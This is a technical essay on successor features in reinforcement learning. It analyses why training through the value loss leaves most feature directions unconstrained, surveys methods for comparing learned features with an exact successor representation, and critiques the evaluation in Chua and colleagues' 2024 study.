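The expression in brackets is a single number that multiplies w. If w predicts the reward perfectly, then R = φ(S′)·w, the number is δ·w, and the gradient is −(δ·w)w. This is the old gradient projected onto w and multiplied by the squared length of w. Chua and colleagues also describe it as a projection.

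The algebra is right, but it does not support the claim about true successor features. If δ is zero, then δ·w is zero, so true successor features minimise the value loss. But features that minimise the loss need not be true successor features, because δ·w is also zero whenever δ is orthogonal to w. For a fixed w, adding a vector orthogonal to w to ψ, even a different one for each state and action, changes no value, target or greedy action. This is an inference from the paper's equation 14, which gives the gradient of the value loss, and Chua and colleagues do not draw it.

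Two features are enough to show the effect. Let γ = 0.9 and w = (1, 0), so that only the first feature carries reward. The agent takes a step without reward and arrives in a state with φ = (0, 1), where the forecast for the next action is (0.9, 2). The correct target for ψ is

(0, 1) + 0.9 × (0.9, 2) = (0.81, 2.8)

Suppose the network outputs (0.81, −50). The action value is 0.81, which is correct. The error δ is (0, 52.8), so the SF-TD loss is about 1,394, but the value loss and its gradient are both zero. If the network had output (0.5, −50) instead, training on the value loss would raise the first number towards 0.81 and leave −50 unchanged.

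With 256 features, the value of a state-action pair constrains its successor features only along the direction of w, leaving the other 255 dimensions unconstrained. The 84-cell maze has 1,008 state-action pairs, so the network would output 258,048 successor features, and for a fixed w the values would place only 1,008 constraints on them.

Touati and colleagues chose a loss on the product of ψ and the task vector because the policy needs only that product, and found that this improved performance. They note that training the full vector would amount to learning each policy's values for every reward the features can express. With the loss on the product, the agent learns each policy's values for only one reward.

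The agents that Chua and colleagues trained with reconstruction and orthogonality losses have the same gap as Simple SF. They also learned ψ through its product with w, and their extra losses shape φ but leave the same directions of ψ unconstrained.

### What else might fix the free directions

Proposition 1 covers only one step with one w. Three other aspects of real training could make up for what the proof lacks.

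The task vector w changes during training, so an error that doesn't affect the value loss under one w can affect it under another. For example, if w moved from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the faulty forecast (0.81, −50) would give a value of about −29.4, and the value loss would rise sharply. How much this helps depends on how far w turns. In the grids, w has to turn because the goal moves between tasks. In the 3D maze, the two tasks swap rewards of +1 and −1 between two boxes. With the same features, −w would fit the new task, and any error at right angles to w is also at right angles to −w, so it would still not affect the value loss.

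The successor features also take w as an input. This looks like a further safeguard, but it weakens the first one. If ψ were a single forecast that had to give correct values for many task vectors, enough of them would determine every feature. Because the network can output a different ψ for each w, it only ever has to be right along the w it has just received. Even perfect values for every possible w would not be enough. With two features, take the true successor features and add

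c · (−w₂, w₁)

where w₁ and w₂ are the two entries of w and c is any number. The addition is at right angles to w whatever w is, so every action value stays correct, yet the forecasts are wrong unless c or w is zero.

The network shares its weights across states, actions and features, so it cannot set each entry of ψ independently. This limits which errors can occur but does not push ψ towards the correct values. The last layer produces ψ by multiplying a list of hidden numbers by a matrix of weights. Under plain gradient descent with a fixed w, each update to that matrix moves ψ only along w. Updates to earlier layers change the hidden numbers and can move ψ in any direction, but only as a side effect of fitting the values. Chua and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the update to each weight separately, so their updates would not stay exactly along w. The loss still contains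 no information about what ψ should be in the other directions.

The values in those directions probably have some structure, because the hidden activations must reflect the agent's position and its distance from the goal. Even a roughly random mixture of these activations could vary smoothly across the maze, so ψ might resemble the SR without any of its entries being a correct forecast.

### Why the matrix is needed

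One way to close the gap is to restore the SF-TD loss. When Chua and colleagues trained an agent with it and their own two losses, learning became unstable in the grids and slower in the 3D maze. Other objectives are designed to approximate the SR matrix itself. Lawson and colleagues prove that, in a finite environment and under certain assumptions, their objective approximates the normalised SR while learning base and successor features together. Touati and colleagues tested a method that splits the SR into two learned factors and whose objective is not solved by outputting zero everywhere. It scored 81 per cent on their scale, higher than all ten successor-feature variants.

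Good performance is weak evidence that ψ is accurate, since an agent can perform well with the wrong values. Of four variants tested on the 3 × 4 grid in *Robust Successor Features*, the one with the largest average value error still chose the best action in 91.3 per cent of states, the second-highest share. Small value errors are not much better evidence about the features. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) proves that the error in how well estimated values satisfy their own TD equation, averaged over certain families of random rewards, depends only on the number of independent features, not on which ones they are.

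A researcher could instead compute the SF-TD loss on a finished network without using it for training. This would immediately expose the forecast of −50, but it would miss a collapsed network, whose features don't distinguish between states, because the loss would be zero. The exact SR would still distinguish between those states because it is computed from the maze and the policy.

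## Ways to compare a feature vector with a matrix of state visits

The exact matrix and the network's output have different shapes. In the 84-cell maze with four headings, each row of the matrix has 336 entries, one per state. A network like that of Chua and colleagues outputs 256 learned features for each state and action, and no feature stands for a particular state. A researcher must convert the two to a common form before subtracting one from the other. Every conversion discards some differences, which limits what the researcher can conclude from a good score.

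### When the shapes match

If a network has one output per state, its outputs can be compared directly with the matrix of state visits. Fang, Aronov and colleagues (2023), in *Neural learning rules for generating flexible predictions and computing the successor representation*, modelled the hippocampus with a recurrent network of this kind. They simulated random walks on a circular track and scored the network's matrix by its mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between each entry and the true one. The recurrent network learned the matrix faster than a feedforward network trained by TD learning. The recurrent network's error rose when the discount used during learning exceeded 0.6, because its activity became unstable. Adding a non-linearity raised that limit to about 0.8.

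Mean absolute error keeps the magnitudes and is in units of visits, but it is hard to interpret without a baseline. At γ = 0.99, the entries in a row sum to at most 100, so in a maze with 336 states, a matrix of zeros would have an error of no more than 0.3.

The paper's reviewers asked why neural activity should encode the exact SR instead of a monotonic function of it, which would preserve the order of the entries but not their sizes. Fang and colleagues replied that exactness may not be necessary. They had tried other ways of scaling the network's connections, and some produced matrices that looked much like the SR. They regard the SR as a convenient way to formalise long-range prediction.

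That is a reasonable answer for a model of the brain, but an agent that computes values also needs the sizes of the entries. For the random agent in the three-cell corridor with γ = 0.5, the exact row for the left cell is (1.467, 0.4, 0.133). A forecast of (0.9, 0.35, 0.1) ranks the cells in the same order. If the left cell gives a reward of 1 and the middle cell a reward of −3, the true value is 0.267, but the forecast gives −0.15. An agent using the forecast would wrongly choose a guaranteed 0 over starting in the left cell.

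### The exact feature target

Fang and colleagues could not use the same score when they gave their network overlapping features instead of one input per state. They note that such inputs do not always have a canonical true transition matrix, so they used the TD loss instead. They warn that networks with the same loss may have different representations.

In a gridworld, the researcher knows which state produced each picture, so there is a true answer to compare with. The researcher runs the network in every state, stacks its base features into Φ, and computes M^πΦ. This exact feature target has one row per state. The version for a particular action averages over the states where the action might lead:

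ψ*(s, a) = Σ_{s′} P(s′|s, a) · (M^πΦ)(s′)

The sum starts with the features of the next state, as in the definition Chua and colleagues use. For the 84-cell maze, the sum gives 1,008 rows of 256 numbers, the same shape as the network's output.

Suppose a network in the corridor has base features (1, 0) for the left cell, (0.6, 0.8) for the middle and (0, 1) for the right. Multiplying these features by the exact matrix gives (1.71, 0.45), (1.12, 1.36) and (0.37, 1.79), in the same order. An agent in the left cell that goes right arrives in the middle, so the correct output for that action is (1.12, 1.36). If it goes left, it stays in the left cell, so the correct output is (1.71, 0.45).

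The raw error depends on the scale of the features and on the discount. A more informative measure divides the squared error by the variation in the target:

Σ‖ψ(s, a) − ψ*(s, a)‖² / Σ‖ψ*(s, a) − ψ̄*‖²

Here ψ̄* is the average target, and both sums run over all state-action pairs. A perfect network scores 0, and a network that outputs the average target everywhere scores 1.

For agents trained through the product ψ·w, it also helps to split each error vector into a part parallel to w, which the value loss corrects, and a part perpendicular to w, which it does not. The error in the earlier forecast of (0.81, −50) is entirely perpendicular to w, which a single total error would not show.

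Comparing against the exact feature target also reveals errors that barely affect the TD loss. If δ is the average TD error in each state, the error in the successor features is M^πδ, which can be up to 1/(1 − γ) times larger. For example, a network that overestimates a feature's discounted sum by 1 in every state of an endless walk has a TD error of only 0.01 at γ = 0.99, or 0.0001 when squared for the loss.

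#### Why a collapsed network passes

This test can mislead because the network supplies Φ, one of the two factors in the target M^πΦ. If the corridor network has collapsed and outputs φ = (0.6, 0.8) in every cell, every row of M^πΦ is (1.2, 1.6). The network then has zero error if it outputs ψ = (1.2, 1.6) everywhere, even though its forecasts are useless.

A researcher who reports the error should therefore also report the rank of Φ, the number of independent directions among its rows. The collapsed network has a rank of 1. In practice, small random differences between states can give a nearly collapsed network full rank, so it is better to look at the singular values, which measure how much Φ varies along each direction. One summary is the participation ratio:

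(Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴

where σ runs over the singular values. It equals k when k singular values are equal and the others are zero. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 255 of 0.01 has a rank of 256, but its participation ratio is about 1.0005.

Even without collapse, a network can score perfectly without predicting visits to every state. With 336 states and at most 256 independent features, each row of M^π could change in at least 80 independent directions without changing M^πΦ. In the six-cell grid, for example, the two features indicate the top row and the goal, so shifting half a visit from A to B changes neither successor feature.

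### Decoding the matrix from the features

Another approach is to train a decoder, a small model that predicts a state's row of the exact SR from the network's successor features for that state. Chua and colleagues used a simple non-linear decoder and scored it by mean squared error. Their network has an output for each action, so the natural targets are the SR rows for each action.

A decoder can undo any rescaling, reordering or invertible mixing of the features, so its score measures whether ψ contains the information needed to compute the SR, not whether ψ is a correct forecast. A flexible decoder can score perfectly even when ψ is not a forecast at all. Suppose a network outputs 1 in the left cell of the corridor, 2 in the middle cell and 3 in the right cell. These numbers are arbitrary labels, but a non-linear decoder can reach zero error by memorising the SR row for each one, such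 as (1.467, 0.4, 0.133) for 1.

A linear decoder has to fit a straight line to each column. For visits to the left cell, its best predictions are 1.333, 0.667 and 0, which are close to the true values of 1.467, 0.4 and 0.133. For visits to the middle cell, it predicts 0.667 from every cell and misses the peak of 1.2. A linear decoder is only restrictive when there are few features. With 256 independent features, it can fit any targets for 256 states.

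The usual protection is to train the decoder on some states and score it only on the others. An agent in one cell may have a similar future whichever way it is facing, so a decoder trained on three headings can nearly copy the answer for the fourth. All four headings of a cell should therefore go in the same set. Neighbouring cells also have similar rows, and a decoder can interpolate between them, so holding out a block of cells is a harder test than holding out scattered ones.

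Held-out states do not reveal how much of the work the decoder is doing. If the picture shows the whole grid, it already determines the agent's state, and a decoder with enough capacity could compute the SR from the picture alone. To measure the network's contribution, the researcher can train the same decoder on other inputs:

- the agent's coordinates and heading
- the base features φ
- the successor features of an untrained network
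- the exact feature target, which shows how well the decoder would do if ψ were correct

To measure how easily the decoder memorises, a control experiment trains it on shuffled targets, giving each state the SR row of another state chosen at random. If the decoder fits the shuffled rows as well as the real ones on its training states, its training score is not evidence that the features encode the SR.

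Comparison with the exact feature target is needed because decoding can fail even when the network is correct. In the six-cell grid, both successor features can be exactly correct, but no linear decoder could recover six independent columns from two features. Partial views cause a similar problem because the decoder must give the same row to two states that look identical, even if their futures differ.

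Mean squared error also needs a baseline. In the corridor, predicting the average row for every cell gives an error of about 0.27, so a decoder with an error near that has learned nothing about individual cells. Some papers multiply the SR by 1 − γ, which divides the mean squared error by 4 at γ = 0.5 and by 10,000 at γ = 0.99 without improving any prediction.

### Comparing similarities between states

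A researcher can avoid a decoder by comparing relations between states. The researcher computes the cosine similarity of the successor features for every pair of states, then does the same for the rows of the SR. This gives two tables with one entry per pair of states, and the correlation between them measures how well they agree. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the entries, so a distortion that preserves this order does not affect it.

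In the corridor, the similarity between the exact rows is 0.553 for neighbouring cells and 0.237 for the two end cells. Any code that makes neighbours more alike than the ends gets this order roughly right, even one that only records the agent's position. Walls make the test harder to pass. In the six-cell grid, a position code makes A and B too similar. The comparison is most informative for pairs like this, where the straight-line distance is a poor guide to the walking distance.

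Rotating the features leaves all the similarities unchanged but changes the product ψ·w, unless w is rotated too. A high correlation therefore supports a claim about how the states are arranged but not about their values. The 336 states form 56,280 pairs, but each state appears in 335 of them, so the pairs are not independent, and counting them as if they were can make the evidence look stronger than it is. A fairer significance test repeatedly shuffles the state labels and recomputes the correlation.

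High discounts also make similarity harder to interpret, because long-range forecasts from different states have a large part in common. For the random agent in the corridor, the similarity between the exact rows for the two ends rises from 0.237 at γ = 0.5 to 0.906 at γ = 0.9 and 0.999 at γ = 0.99, because the agent eventually spends about a third of its time in each cell wherever it starts. An average similarity close to 1 therefore does not prove collapse. Chua and colleagues used average similarity, together with poor clustering scores, as evidence of collapse. Comparing the network's average similarity with that of the exact feature target would show how much of the similarity comes from the discount. Subtracting the average row before computing similarities removes most of the common part.

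The exact feature target is also a better reference than the SR for the correlation. The dot products between rows of M^πΦ are the entries of M^πΦΦᵀ(M^π)ᵀ, and those between rows of M^π are the entries of M^π(M^π)ᵀ. The two matrices of dot products agree up to scale if the states' base feature vectors all have the same length and are orthogonal to each other. Otherwise, correct successor features can score below 1 against the SR.

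Plotting the features is a less formal version of the same idea. Chua and colleagues used UMAP to reduce their features to two dimensions and coloured each point by its location in the maze, to see whether nearby places had similar features. They caution that well-clustered features did not always lead to effective policies, especially in agents trained with an orthogonality loss.

### Eigenvectors

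An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, by a factor called the eigenvalue. The random agent's transition matrix in the corridor has three:

| Eigenvector (left, middle, right) | Eigenvalue of P | Eigenvalue of M at γ = 0.5 | Eigenvalue of M at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 0.5 | 1.333 | 1.818 |
| (1, −2, 1) | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.690 |

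The transition matrix P and the successor representation M have the same eigenvectors, and an eigenvalue λ of P corresponds to an eigenvalue 1/(1 − γλ) of M. The second eigenvector separates the left end from the right. In a maze with several rooms, eigenvectors with large eigenvalues tend to separate the rooms.

A neighbouring field has used exact eigenvectors as an answer key for years. The Laplacian representation describes each state by its entries in a few eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian, a matrix built from the agent's transitions. Gomez, Bowling and Machado (2023), in *Proper Laplacian Representation Learning*, list several definitions of this matrix. When P is symmetric, one of them is

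L = I − (1 − γ)(I − γP)⁻¹

which is the identity minus the normalised SR. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues are those of the SR with the largest.

Gomez and colleagues trained a network to output 11 eigenvectors from the agent's coordinates, using 200,000 transitions of a random agent in each of three grids. They then measured the cosine similarity between the learned and true eigenvectors, averaged over 60 training runs. In a larger test on 12 grids, their method closely approximated the true eigenvectors in all but one, GridRoomSym-4, and was significantly more accurate than an earlier method in nine. If GridRoomSym-4 is symmetric, as its name suggests, repeated eigenvalues may explain the exception, because linear combinations of eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue are also eigenvectors, so there is no unique set to compare with.

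The score has to ignore differences that have no meaning. An eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, so *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* (2021) uses the absolute value of the cosine, averaged over dimensions. Some training objectives are also satisfied by any rotation of the true eigenvectors, which would score poorly if the vectors were compared one at a time. *The Laplacian in RL* (2018) instead measures how well the learned features span the same space as the true eigenvectors. It applies this test in a four-room grid to networks that receive a state's index, its coordinates or a picture. A good result means the true eigenvectors could be recovered from the features, but not that any single feature is one of them.

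M has the same eigenvectors whatever the discount (at γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, for example), so comparing eigenvectors alone could miss a network whose predictions extend much too far ahead. The eigenvalues change with γ, and Gomez and colleagues score them separately by relative error.

This test needs to be adapted for successor features, because each column of M^πΦ is a mixture of the eigenvectors of M^π, and the mixture depends on Φ. The researcher can use a singular value decomposition to extract the main directions of variation across states, then compare those with the eigenvectors. For a symmetric M^π, the two sets agree if ΦΦᵀ is the identity matrix, as with a one-hot code. With correlated features, they can differ even when ψ is correct, so the exact feature target, M^πΦ, is again the better reference.

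Comparing eigenvectors suits random agents better than agents heading for a goal. If the corridor agent always goes right and the episode ends on arrival, every eigenvalue of M is 1 at any discount, and M has only one independent eigenvector. Laplacian methods usually avoid this by averaging P with its transpose, but the average is the same for an agent that walks the corridor in the opposite direction. Singular vectors exist for any matrix and preserve the direction of travel, so they are the safer choice for a trained agent.

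Gomez and colleagues also point out that earlier researchers chose their training settings by comparing results with the true eigenvectors. This is impossible in an environment where the eigenvectors are unknown, and Gomez and colleagues found that the best settings differed between environments. A successor-feature method tuned against the exact SR in small grids could have the same problem. The objective Gomez and colleagues propose needs less tuning, and *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (2026) and *Universal Sample-Based Embeddings of Higher-Order Objects* (2026) have since adopted it.

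### Predicting returns for random rewards

The most practical test is to use the successor features to predict returns. The researcher draws many random task vectors w′, multiplies the network's successor features by each one, and compares the results with the exact returns. If the network takes the task vector as an input, as Chua and colleagues' network does, that input must remain the original w. Changing it would make the network predict successor features for a different policy, to which the exact matrix does not apply.

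When the entries of w′ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error in the return equals ‖ψ − ψ*‖², the squared error against the exact feature target. The test then gives no information beyond this error, and a collapsed network also passes it.

Drawing rewards for states instead of features removes this loophole. The researcher gives each state a reward, finds the w′ for which Φw′ fits those rewards most closely, and compares ψ·w′ with the exact value. A collapsed network can only represent an equal reward in every cell. If the right cell of the corridor gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, the best fit is therefore 1/3 in each cell, and the predicted value is 0.667 everywhere, while the exact values are 0.133, 0.4 and 1.467.

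Testing every single-state reward in this way produces an estimate of the whole matrix:

M̂ = ΨΦ⁺

The successor representation M can be estimated by least squares as M̂ = ΨΦ⁺, where Ψ holds the network's successor features and Φ the base features, each with one row per state, and Φ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Φ. This decoder has no trained parameters, so it cannot memorise M. If the states' base features are linearly independent and Ψ is correct, M̂ equals M. With fewer features than states, even a correct Ψ gives only an approximation, MΦΦ⁺. Researchers can compute this approximation exactly and compare it with M̂ to separate errors in Ψ from the limits of Φ.

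These tests measure how well the network evaluates its present policy under new rewards. They do not measure how well the agent would perform if it changed its policy to suit them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound that connects the two. If rewards are linear in the features, the gap between the value of the agent's policy for a task and the best possible value is at most

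3‖w‖ / (1 − γ) · max ‖ψ̂ − ψ‖

where ψ̂ is the network's forecast, ψ is the true one for that policy, and the maximum is over all states and actions. At γ = 0.99 and with a task vector of length 1, the error is multiplied by 300. In a maze with a single reward of 1, no value can exceed 1, so the bound says nothing useful unless the largest error is below about 0.0033. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.1, it would have to be below 0.00033.

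The bound guarantees a good policy when the errors are small, but the policy can also be good when they are large, because an error at right angles to w does not affect the agent's choices. A researcher who finds a large feature error still has to measure the returns to know whether it matters for the present task.

Sun and colleagues compared predicted values with the returns of recorded trajectories from a simulated walking robot, using Spearman's correlation. Three versions of HILP, an existing method, all ranked rewards roughly correctly. The version trained directly on images ranked values less accurately and collected less reward than a version given the robot's physical state. This suggests that successor features can be poor even when the base features are good enough to predict rewards. Because Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, the test would not have shown whether every predicted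 value was ten times too large.

The methods support different claims about a network, as long as the researcher reports the necessary checks with them:

| Method | Differences it ignores | Claim it can support | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error against M | None, but it needs one output per state | The network forecasts visits accurately | The score of a matrix of zeros |
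| Exact feature target | Differences between states that Φ does not represent | ψ correctly forecasts the network's own features | Singular values of Φ; error along w and at right angles to it |
| Linear decoder | Scaling and invertible linear mixing | The SR is available from ψ by a weighted sum | Held-out states; decoders trained on φ, position and an untrained network |
| Non-linear decoder | Almost any distortion that keeps states distinct | ψ contains enough information to compute the SR | The same controls, plus shuffled targets |
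| Rank correlation of similarities | Rotation, overall scale and monotonic distortion | States with similar futures have similar features | Results for pairs separated by walls; the same score for a position code |
| Eigenvectors | Sign and discount; also rotation if only the spaces are compared | The features capture the large-scale structure of the agent's movement | Eigenvalue errors; any repeated eigenvalues |
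| Returns for random state rewards | Errors that cancel in the chosen rewards | ψ gives accurate values for new rewards under the same policy | How the rewards were drawn; how well Φ can fit them |

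## What the published comparison found

The fullest published test of deep successor features against an exact SR still appears to be Chua and colleagues' 2024 study. They trained six kinds of successor-feature agent in two small grids and compared each with an analytically computed SR, using a decoder and a rank correlation. Their own method, Simple SF, had the highest average correlation, about 0.33. This number is hard to interpret because untrained networks scored up to 0.26. The experiment also lacked several controls that would distinguish a forecast of the agent's future from simpler kinds of knowledge.

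### Two grids and six agents

Both grids measure 10 × 10 cells. In Center-Wall, a vertical wall divides the grid in two. In the first task, the wall's only gap is at the bottom and the goal is in the top left corner. In the second, the gap moves to the top and the goal to the bottom right corner. In Inverted-LWalls, two L-shaped walls leave a single path through the middle, which the agent has to take to reach a goal on the left or the right. In this grid, only the goal moves between tasks.

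Each agent trained for one million frames per task and went through the pair of tasks twice, for four million frames in all. Chua and colleagues repeated every experiment with five random seeds. They trained some agents with a full view of the grid and others with a partial view.

The six agents differ mainly in how they obtain their base features or avoid collapse:

- Simple SF uses only the value loss and the reward loss.
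- The reconstruction agent also learns to predict the next picture.
- The orthogonality agent also pushes the base features of different states apart.
- The random-feature agent never trains its base features.
- The pretrained agent uses a method called APS to learn features before it sees any rewards.
- The three-loss agent, which Chua and colleagues call "SF + Q-TD + Reward", adds the SF-TD loss to the two losses of Simple SF.

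A DQN agent, which has no successor features, took part in the reward experiments but not in the comparison with the SR.

### The decoder's errors

Chua and colleagues trained a simple non-linear decoder to predict the SR from successor features in Center-Wall. They tested every agent except the three-loss one, with both partial and full views. Simple SF had low errors with both views. The reconstruction and random-feature agents had low errors with the partial view but high errors with the full view, where they report that the features are sparser.

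The ten mean squared errors that Chua and colleagues plot range from 0.084 to 11.764. Six are below 0.75 and four are above 7. Three of the high ones are almost identical, at 7.011, 7.014 and 7.020, possibly because the three decoders learned nothing about individual states and predicted the same average row everywhere. Chua and colleagues do not report the error of such a decoder, so readers cannot check this from the paper.

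A baseline would also help to interpret the low errors. The grid has about 324 combinations of position and heading. With a discount of 0.99, an agent that spent equal time in each would have SR entries of about 0.31, and predicting zero everywhere would give an error of about 0.1. An error of 0.084 would be poor by that standard. But if the matrix contains very large entries, as it does when an agent spins on the spot or stays at the goal forever, the same error could be excellent. The errors above 7 suggest that the matrix had some large entries, unless the large values came from the decoders' predictions.

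Chua and colleagues also do not say whether they tested the decoder on states left out of its training data, so a low error could partly reflect memorisation.

### Correlations before and after training

For the second comparison, Chua and colleagues correlated successor features with the SR at each position and heading. They used Spearman's rank correlation because the entries of an SR are not normally distributed. The table gives the average score of each agent before and after training, as Chua and colleagues report them:

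| Agent | Center-Wall, partial view | Center-Wall, full view | Inverted-LWalls, partial view | Inverted-LWalls, full view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple SF | 0.24 → 0.32 | 0.11 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.34 | 0.11 → 0.33 |
| Orthogonality | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.11 → 0.34 | 0.25 → 0.28 | 0.11 → 0.32 |
| Three losses | 0.21 → 0.34 | 0.10 → 0.26 | 0.22 → 0.29 | 0.12 → 0.29 |
| Reconstruction | 0.23 → 0.29 | 0.11 → 0.10 | 0.26 → 0.30 | 0.11 → 0.10 |
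| Random features | 0.25 → 0.29 | 0.11 → 0.06 | 0.25 → 0.26 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Pretrained (APS) | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.04 → 0.18 | 0.19 → 0.19 | 0.05 → 0.20 |

Simple SF is the most consistent of the six agents. Its final scores average 0.33 over the four settings, compared with 0.31 for the orthogonality agent, about 0.30 for the three-loss agent and no more than 0.20 for the others. It ranks first in both versions of Inverted-LWalls and second in both versions of Center-Wall.

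In Center-Wall with a partial view, the three-loss agent finished with a correlation of 0.34 after a gain of 0.13, while Simple SF finished at 0.32 after a gain of 0.07. These numbers contradict the caption, where Chua and colleagues write that their agent, Simple SF, has the highest correlation and the greatest improvement.

That exception is interesting because only the three-loss agent's training corrects every entry of ψ, so its ψ should be closer to a true forecast. But the three-loss agent gained less than Simple SF in the other three settings. Its training was also unstable, and the SF-TD loss favours features that are easy to forecast, so the results do not show whether the missing constraint matters in practice.

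All of these correlations are modest. At a Spearman correlation of 0.33, a straight line through the ranks accounts for about 11 per cent of their variation. Chua and colleagues say in their discussion that their features correlate well with the SR, which is generous unless the highest attainable score is far below 1.

#### What the spread measures

Chua and colleagues print a standard deviation beside each average, for example 0.32 ± 0.08. It appears to measure variation between cells, not between the five training runs. Their heat map for Simple SF in Center-Wall with a partial view has one score for each of 81 cells. These scores have a mean of 0.322 and a standard deviation of 0.085. Before training, the figures are 0.247 and 0.097. Truncated to two decimal places, all four figures match the published values.

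The paper therefore gives no measure of how much the correlations vary between runs. Simple SF's lead of 0.01 over the orthogonality agent in Inverted-LWalls and its deficit of 0.02 against the three-loss agent in Center-Wall could easily be due to chance. The larger differences with a full view, such as 0.33 against 0.10 for the reconstruction agent, are less likely to be due to chance.

In the heat maps for the same setting, the trained agent's scores range from 0.157 to 0.513 across the 81 cells. The correlation fell during training in 18 of those cells, compared with three when the agent had a full view.

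The highest scores are mostly in the left-hand column, directly below the goal. With a partial view, Simple SF averages 0.49 across the eight cells there, not counting the bottom corner. The random-feature agent averages 0.50 in the same cells, and the reconstruction and orthogonality agents average 0.47. Good agreement near the goal therefore does not depend on learned base features, at least with a partial view. With a full view, the random-feature agent averages only 0.08 in these cells, while Simple SF rises from about zero to 0.50.

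### Details missing from the method

Chua and colleagues do not explain how they matched successor features to entries of the SR when they computed Spearman's correlation. The correlation requires pairs of numbers, but each action has 256 successor features and a row of the SR has about 324 entries. Anyone repeating the analysis would first have to decide how to match them.

They may have taken one state, measured how similar its successor features are to those of every other state, and compared this list of similarities with the state's row of the SR. Both lists have one entry per state, and comparing them gives a single score for each starting state, which would fit the heat maps. They probably did not pair the first feature with the first state, the second with the second and so on. Learned features come in an arbitrary order, so an untrained network should then score about zero on average,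 but the untrained networks in the table mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.26.

If this is what they did, even perfect forecasts would not always score 1. Take the corridor agent that always goes right, with γ = 0.5 and an episode that ends in the right cell. With a one-hot code, its exact successor features are the SR rows:

| Start | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
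| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From the middle cell the agent will visit the right cell and never the left one, so the SR ranks right above left. But the middle row has a cosine similarity of 0.488 with the left row and 0.447 with the right row, which is the opposite order. Spearman's formula for lists without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of entries and d is the difference between an entry's two ranks. For the middle cell this gives 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The scores for the left and right cells are 1 and about 0.87, so the average is 0.79 even though every forecast is exactly right. The problem is that similarity is symmetric and travel towards a goal is not. Comparing the similarities with those between SR rows, instead of with the SR entries, would give this agent a score of 1.

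It is also unclear how the scores were weighted. Chua and colleagues write in their appendix that they adjusted the correlations for actions the agent seldom chooses and for positions and headings it seldom reaches, but the main text does not contain the details they refer to. In both versions of Center-Wall, a plain average over the 81 cells reproduces Simple SF's published scores, so any weighting must have been applied within the individual cell scores. Weighting the cells by visits could produce a noticeably higher average, because an agent spends much of its time on the way to the goal, where some of the scores are highest.

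Chua and colleagues trained the agents with a discount factor of 0.99, but for the matrix they state only that γ is at least 0 and below 1. They may well have used 0.99 for both, which would be natural. A matrix computed with γ = 0.9 would mainly describe the next ten steps, compared with the next hundred at 0.99.

The paper also does not say which checkpoint it used. "After training" could mean the end of the first task, the end of all four million frames, or the end of a separate run on one task. The Center-Wall heat maps offer a clue, because their blank cells include the top left corner and a vertical line with a gap at the bottom, which is the layout of the first task. If the networks had just finished the second task, the matrix would describe a layout they had last trained on a million frames earlier.

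Counting starts from the next state for the successor features and from the present state for the matrix. This difference barely affects a rank correlation, because only the starting state's entry can move relative to the others in a row's ranking. Without ties, moving one of n entries can change a Spearman correlation by at most 6/(n + 1), or about 0.02 for 324 states.

Chua and colleagues link to a code repository on their first page but describe the code in their appendix as awaiting release. Anyone replicating the comparison would need to settle these points from the code, or compute the score under each reading and report how much the score changes.

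### What an untrained network already knows

With a partial view, Simple SF already had about three quarters of its final correlation before training. Convolutional networks tend to give similar outputs for similar images, even with random weights. When an agent takes one step forward, most of what it saw before is still in view, only closer. Neighbouring states therefore get similar outputs, and they also tend to have high entries in each other's rows of the SR.

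Chua and colleagues partly address this problem by also reporting the scores before training. The gain from training is the fairer measure, and with a partial view it is small, at 0.07 in Center-Wall and 0.08 in Inverted-LWalls. The random-feature agent gained 0.03 and 0.01 in the same settings, so learning the base features added perhaps 0.04 to 0.07 to the correlation.

The evidence is much better when the agent has a full view of the grid. Untrained networks scored only about 0.11, probably because pictures of the whole grid differ in just a few pixels when the agent moves. With training, Simple SF's score rose by 0.22 in both grids, while the random-feature agent's score fell. The pictures did not change during training, so their similarity cannot explain Simple SF's gain. Simple SF learned something that made its features more like the SR. The orthogonality agent learned something similar,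 and its score rose by 0.22 in one grid and 0.20 in the other.

The decoder comparison has no such control, although Chua and colleagues already had the untrained networks to run it on.

### Forecast or map?

A network could have learned where the agent is without learning where the agent will go. Nearby cells are usually quick to reach, so a map of the grid would correlate with the successor representation even if it contained no information about the agent's policy.

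True successor features would also make many nearby states look alike. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* notes that, depending on the base features, a state's successor features tend to resemble those of the next state and differ from those of states the agent cannot reach. A correct forecast should therefore vary smoothly across the grid, but a map would too.

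The simplest control is to compute the same correlation for a code that contains only straight-line distances. Each cell could have one feature per location, highest at the cell itself and falling off evenly in every direction, regardless of walls. If this code scored about 0.33, the trained networks' correlation would show only that they encode location. At 0.15, most of that correlation would need another explanation.

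Pairs of cells separated by a wall are a harder test. In Center-Wall's first task, the two cells on either side of the wall in the top row are two cells apart in a straight line, but to get from one to the other the agent has to move down nine cells, across two and back up nine, which takes 20 moves plus the turns. A researcher could compute the correlation using only pairs like this, or statistically remove the effect of straight-line distance before computing it.

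The design also allows a test that Chua and colleagues did not report. The gap and the goal are in different places in the two Center-Wall tasks, so each task has its own exact matrix for nearly the same set of cells. After the first task, a researcher could score the network's features against both matrices. Features that forecast where the agent will go should match the first task's matrix clearly better than the second's, while features that only map locations should match both about equally well. Repeating the test in Inverted-LWalls, where the walls do not move, would show whether the features reflect the agent's route to a particular goal or only the layout of the walls.

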